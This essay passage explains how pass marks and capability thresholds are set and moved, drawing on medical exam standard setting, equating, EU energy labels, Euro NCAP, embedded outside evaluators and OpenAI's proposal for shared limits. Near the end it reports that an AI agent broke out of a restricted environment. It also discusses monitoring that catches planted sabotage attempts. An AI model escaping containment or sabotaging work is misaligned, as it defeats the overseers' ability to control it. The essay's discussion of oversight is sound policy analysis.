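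Burr, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Standard setting anchor statements*, object to basing a pass mark on difficulty at all. They propose that judges instead consider how important it is for candidates to know what each question tests. In the example, the nurses accept that a borderline product will get vague chest pain wrong one time in ten. A hospital that set its threshold by importance might refuse any product with that error rate, however well it handled appointments.

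No method can discover the correct pass mark. *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* points out that there is no gold standard and the result depends on the method and the judges. *Reconsidering the Cut Score of Korean National Medical Licensing Examination* treats the choice as policymaking, not a mathematical technique. Still, later drift is easier to spot if a hospital keeps the nurses' estimates and their description of the borderline product. Anyone who wants a higher pass mark then has to say which estimate was wrong or how the job has changed.

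### Keeping the pass mark equally hard

When the hospital replaces old questions, the same pass mark may become easier or harder to reach. Equating is the adjustment that corrects for this. In the simplest version, the same group of products takes both tests, and the hospital finds the new score that is as far above or below the group's average as the old pass mark was:

new mark = new average + (new spread / old spread) × (old mark − old average).

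Here the spread is the standard deviation of the products' scores. Suppose the products average 78 on the old test with a spread of 8, and 72 on the new one with a spread of 10. An old pass mark of 80 then becomes

72 + (10/8) × (80 − 78) = 74.5.

If the hospital kept the mark at 80, it would demand more from the software for no reason connected with the job.

Developers withdraw old models, so the old and new tests are often given to different models. A lower average on the new test could mean that its questions are harder or that the models are weaker. To tell which, testers include some of the same questions in both tests. If the new models do as well as the old ones on the shared questions but worse on the rest, the new questions are probably harder.

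Equating keeps the threshold from shifting by accident when a test is repaired, but it can fail if answers have leaked. If leaks had added five points to every product's score on the old test, the hospital would mistake those points for extra difficulty in the new test and set the new pass mark about six points too low. The error grows from five points to six because the new test's scores are more spread out. Leaks among the shared questions cause a similar error, because they make newer products look more capable than they are.

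The two tests also have to measure the same ability. For the company that moved its 80% requirement from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro, a straight line through the two Claude models' scores on both tests would put the equivalent mark on Pro at about 55%. That estimate is unreliable because two models are far too few, 80% lies well below both of their Verified scores, and both tests contain broken tasks. The company would do better to run several models of middling ability on both tests, or to set a new pass mark from scratch.

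### Energy labels and crash-test stars

The EU openly raised the standard for its energy label because too many products met it. Fridges used to have grades up to A+++. According to the energy commissioner Kadri Simson, quoted in EUbusiness' *Energy efficiency labels*, over 90% of products were graded A+ or better by the end of February 2021. The European Commission (2021) explained that the classes below D were virtually empty, and that consumers found the difference between A++ and A+++ less obvious. Surveys suggested that a plain A to G scale would guide them better.

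The EU returned to that scale on March 1, 2021 for fridges, dishwashers, washing machines and displays, and on September 1 for lamps. As the European Commission (2020) warned, an A+++ fridge could become a C even though it was as efficient as before, and an A++ dishwasher could become an E. The Commission planned to leave class A empty at first to make room for better products.

The EU also decided in advance what would prompt the next tightening of its energy label classes. BEUC's *The new energy label* (2017), a factsheet from a European consumer organization, puts the trigger at 30% of products in class A, or 50% in classes A and B together. A document from the Council of the EU (2015) describes the purpose as encouraging manufacturers to make ever more efficient products and keeping the top classes from becoming overcrowded.

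There is less evidence that rescaling worked than that the old label was crowded. The Commission estimated that the new labels might save up to 38 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, about as much electricity as Hungary uses, according to Topten's *New Energy Label since 1. March 2021*. That is a forecast, and it doesn't separate the effect of rescaling from what the old labels would have achieved.

Euro NCAP, a European crash-testing program that began in 1997, gives new cars up to five stars and periodically makes its tests harder. The Fiat Punto earned five stars for protecting adult occupants in 2005, but no stars when Euro NCAP tested it again in 2017. The 2017 rating covered more than the 2005 one, including technology that helps drivers avoid crashes, so part of the drop came from a broader definition of safety.

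Crash records suggest that the stars measure something useful. In *Comparison Between Euro NCAP Test Results and Real-World Crash Data* (2010), Kullgren, Lie and Tingvall found that the risk of fatal injury in Swedish crashes was 68% lower in five-star cars than in two-star ones, with a wide margin of error. But the study compared cars with different ratings, so it can't show how much raising the requirements improved safety.

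### When an upward ratchet serves the public

An efficient fridge, unlike a positional signal, keeps its value when the neighbors have one too, and a safer car protects its passengers however safe other cars are. Raising a requirement can therefore benefit the public when the extra performance is valuable in itself and the test measures it.

Even then, the benefit has to justify the cost, regardless of how many fridges are in class A. Suppose a fridge lasts 12 years, electricity costs €0.30 per kilowatt-hour, and each step up in efficiency adds €100 to the price. Cutting yearly use from 200 to 150 kilowatt-hours saves €180 over the fridge's life. Cutting it further to 130 saves only €72, so that step is worthwhile only if cleaner air and lower emissions are worth at least another €28.

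The same reasoning can justify a higher pass mark for AI models that give dangerous advice or miss emergencies, but not requiring software that translates leaflets to score two more points on GPQA Diamond. It applies only to pass marks, not to capability thresholds.

The consequences of a low grade also matter. Shops can still sell a fridge that rescaling moves from A+++ to C, because the EU's separate ecodesign rules set the minimum standard for sale. But if a hospital's contract required class A, the same rescaling would rule out a fridge that met the hospital's needs. A contract that set a maximum electricity use instead would still allow that fridge.

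### One test to accept products and another to rank them

AI buyers could copy the separation between the label and the legal minimum. The hospital would use a fixed acceptance test to decide which products are good enough, and a harder test to compare those that pass. It could replace the harder test as often as it liked without changing the pass mark. Using two tests removes the main reason to raise a threshold when many products pass, but it fails if the hospital always buys the top scorer, because a product would then have to come first on the harder test and the pass mark would hardly matter.

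The best acceptance test is a private sample of the buyer's own work, like the data that US guidance asks agencies to use. It guards against leaks and narrow training, and a fresh sample each year would show whether the work had become more demanding. But messages from a quiet summer may be of little use for judging how a model would perform in a winter flu outbreak. A small hospital may have too few emergencies to test on. It could pool messages with other hospitals, but that would raise the risk of some leaking.

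Ranking tests and acceptance tests both need rules for when to replace them. Akhtar and colleagues recommend criteria for retiring or revising benchmarks. Their saturation index suits a ranking test, but an acceptance test needs different conditions for replacement.

| What the evaluator finds | Response for a ranking test | Response for an acceptance test |
|---|---|---|
| The leading models' scores are too close to separate | Add harder or more numerous questions | Keep the test and the pass mark |
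| A product known to be inadequate passes | Check whether the test ranks other products correctly | Repair the test before using it again |
| Scores fall sharply on fresh questions of equal difficulty | Replace the old questions | Replace the old questions and check the pass mark |
| The buyer's work changes | Check that the ranking still reflects the work | Set a new pass mark for the new work |

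Stated conditions make it harder to drop a test just because many models pass, or to keep a broken one because it makes a particular developer look good. These conditions can still fail if the evaluator chooses which tests to check. A developer that audits only the tests on which it trails will find real faults, but it will miss those in the tests on which it leads. Auditing every test regularly, on dates fixed in advance, would make such selective checking harder.

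### Written reasons for each change

A written explanation is most useful when someone may be changing a threshold because it has become inconvenient. A good explanation would say what had changed in the work, the harm or the test, and report how current models do under both the old and new thresholds. Some European shoppers could make a similar comparison in 2021. According to Topten, appliances could come with both the old and new energy labels that year because manufacturers had begun supplying the new one before the March switch.

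In 2025, METR reviewed OpenAI's method for assessing the dangers of its open-weight gpt-oss models and recommended clear criteria for the company's capability thresholds. OpenAI responded by publicly listing the recommendations it had applied and its reasons (METR, 2025).

METR originally compared an early draft of OpenAI's paper with the published version to describe how OpenAI followed up on the advice about criteria. OpenAI considered the draft confidential and asked METR to remove the comparison. METR did so and says its conclusions stayed the same, but readers lost a way to see how OpenAI's account had changed. Written reasons can also be incomplete or wrong, so somebody outside the company needs enough access to check them.

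### Outsiders who judge the evidence

An outside reviewer can find flaws in a developer's evidence and run its own tests, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate. It criticized a staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative answer. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but later evidence, including its own tests of the model, persuaded it.

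In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The company wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators need expertise and shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members use company equipment, and Anthropic can require some redactions. But Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

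*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, which bears on Anthropic's threshold for a doubling in the pace of AI progress. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR was allowed to disclose these redactions and to list important evidence it couldn't discuss. Readers still have to trust METR's judgment to a large extent, and much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

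On November 16, OpenAI announced its own program with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as apparently much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the program falls short of Altman's promise.

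The terms differ between assessors. Apollo Research has six people working inside OpenAI for four months, and OpenAI can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavorable. But Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of the company's alignment tests, starting in early December. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant any further access they request.

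Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious limit for capability thresholds, which can matter long before release, as they did for Astra. Apollo argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the finished model couldn't have caught problems such as the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier. Under Transluce's terms, outsiders may be able to find such a problem in time but not to tell the public.

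An assessor that hopes to be invited back may also soften its criticism. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details. Transluce has some protection from this pressure because it accepts no payment from OpenAI and will report which requests for access the company declined. It will also send its complete findings to an independent safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

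Outside assessment mainly addresses the incentive to declare a model below a threshold when the evidence is doubtful. It does less to stop a developer from moving the threshold, because the developer still sets it. A regulator or standards body could set thresholds instead. It would have less reason to loosen them for commercial advantage, but it would usually know less about the models, and developers could lobby it.

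### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

Developers could also agree on common thresholds, so that a cautious company wouldn't fall behind. OpenAI proposed this on November 30, 2026, in *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. Its first principle is "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" (quoted in Downes, 2026). The second is that developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold.

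*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. OpenAI argues that shared rules are needed because caution puts a company at a disadvantage. For example, it says it stopped training and testing its strongest models in September after an AI agent broke out of a restricted environment, and that this decision came "at a real competitive cost".

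In the game between two developers, this kind of promise failed when a developer secretly loosened its threshold. OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify who would check, what would happen to a company that broke the rules, or where the first limit should be.

OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. For a passage of N pieces, it equals

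exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N),

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next.

A common measure would make it harder for a company to move its threshold by rewording it, but developers would have to agree on the passages and the units. If one model divides text into pieces twice as long as another's, it can have a perplexity of 100 where the other has 10, even though they predict the passage equally well. A model trained on leaked passages would also look more capable than it is. A bigger problem is that perplexity doesn't measure what a model can do with tools or after further training, so two models with the same score could differ widely in hacking ability. Developers would therefore need separate tests for particular dangers alongside a limit on perplexity.

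A limit can change and still be a real limit if the condition for changing it is published in advance, as it is for the EU's energy label. Developers could similarly agree to raise a limit only after outsiders confirm that monitoring caught, for example, 99% of planted sabotage attempts. OpenAI's proposal contains no such figure, so for now it does little to refute Downes's objection that evolving limits amount to no limits.

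The phrase "relative to people" could also cause drift. If human abilities include what people can do with AI tools, each new model would make people more capable and could raise the limit for the next one. A fixed description of what people must be able to check and stop would prevent this and keep the limit the same no matter how many developers reached it.
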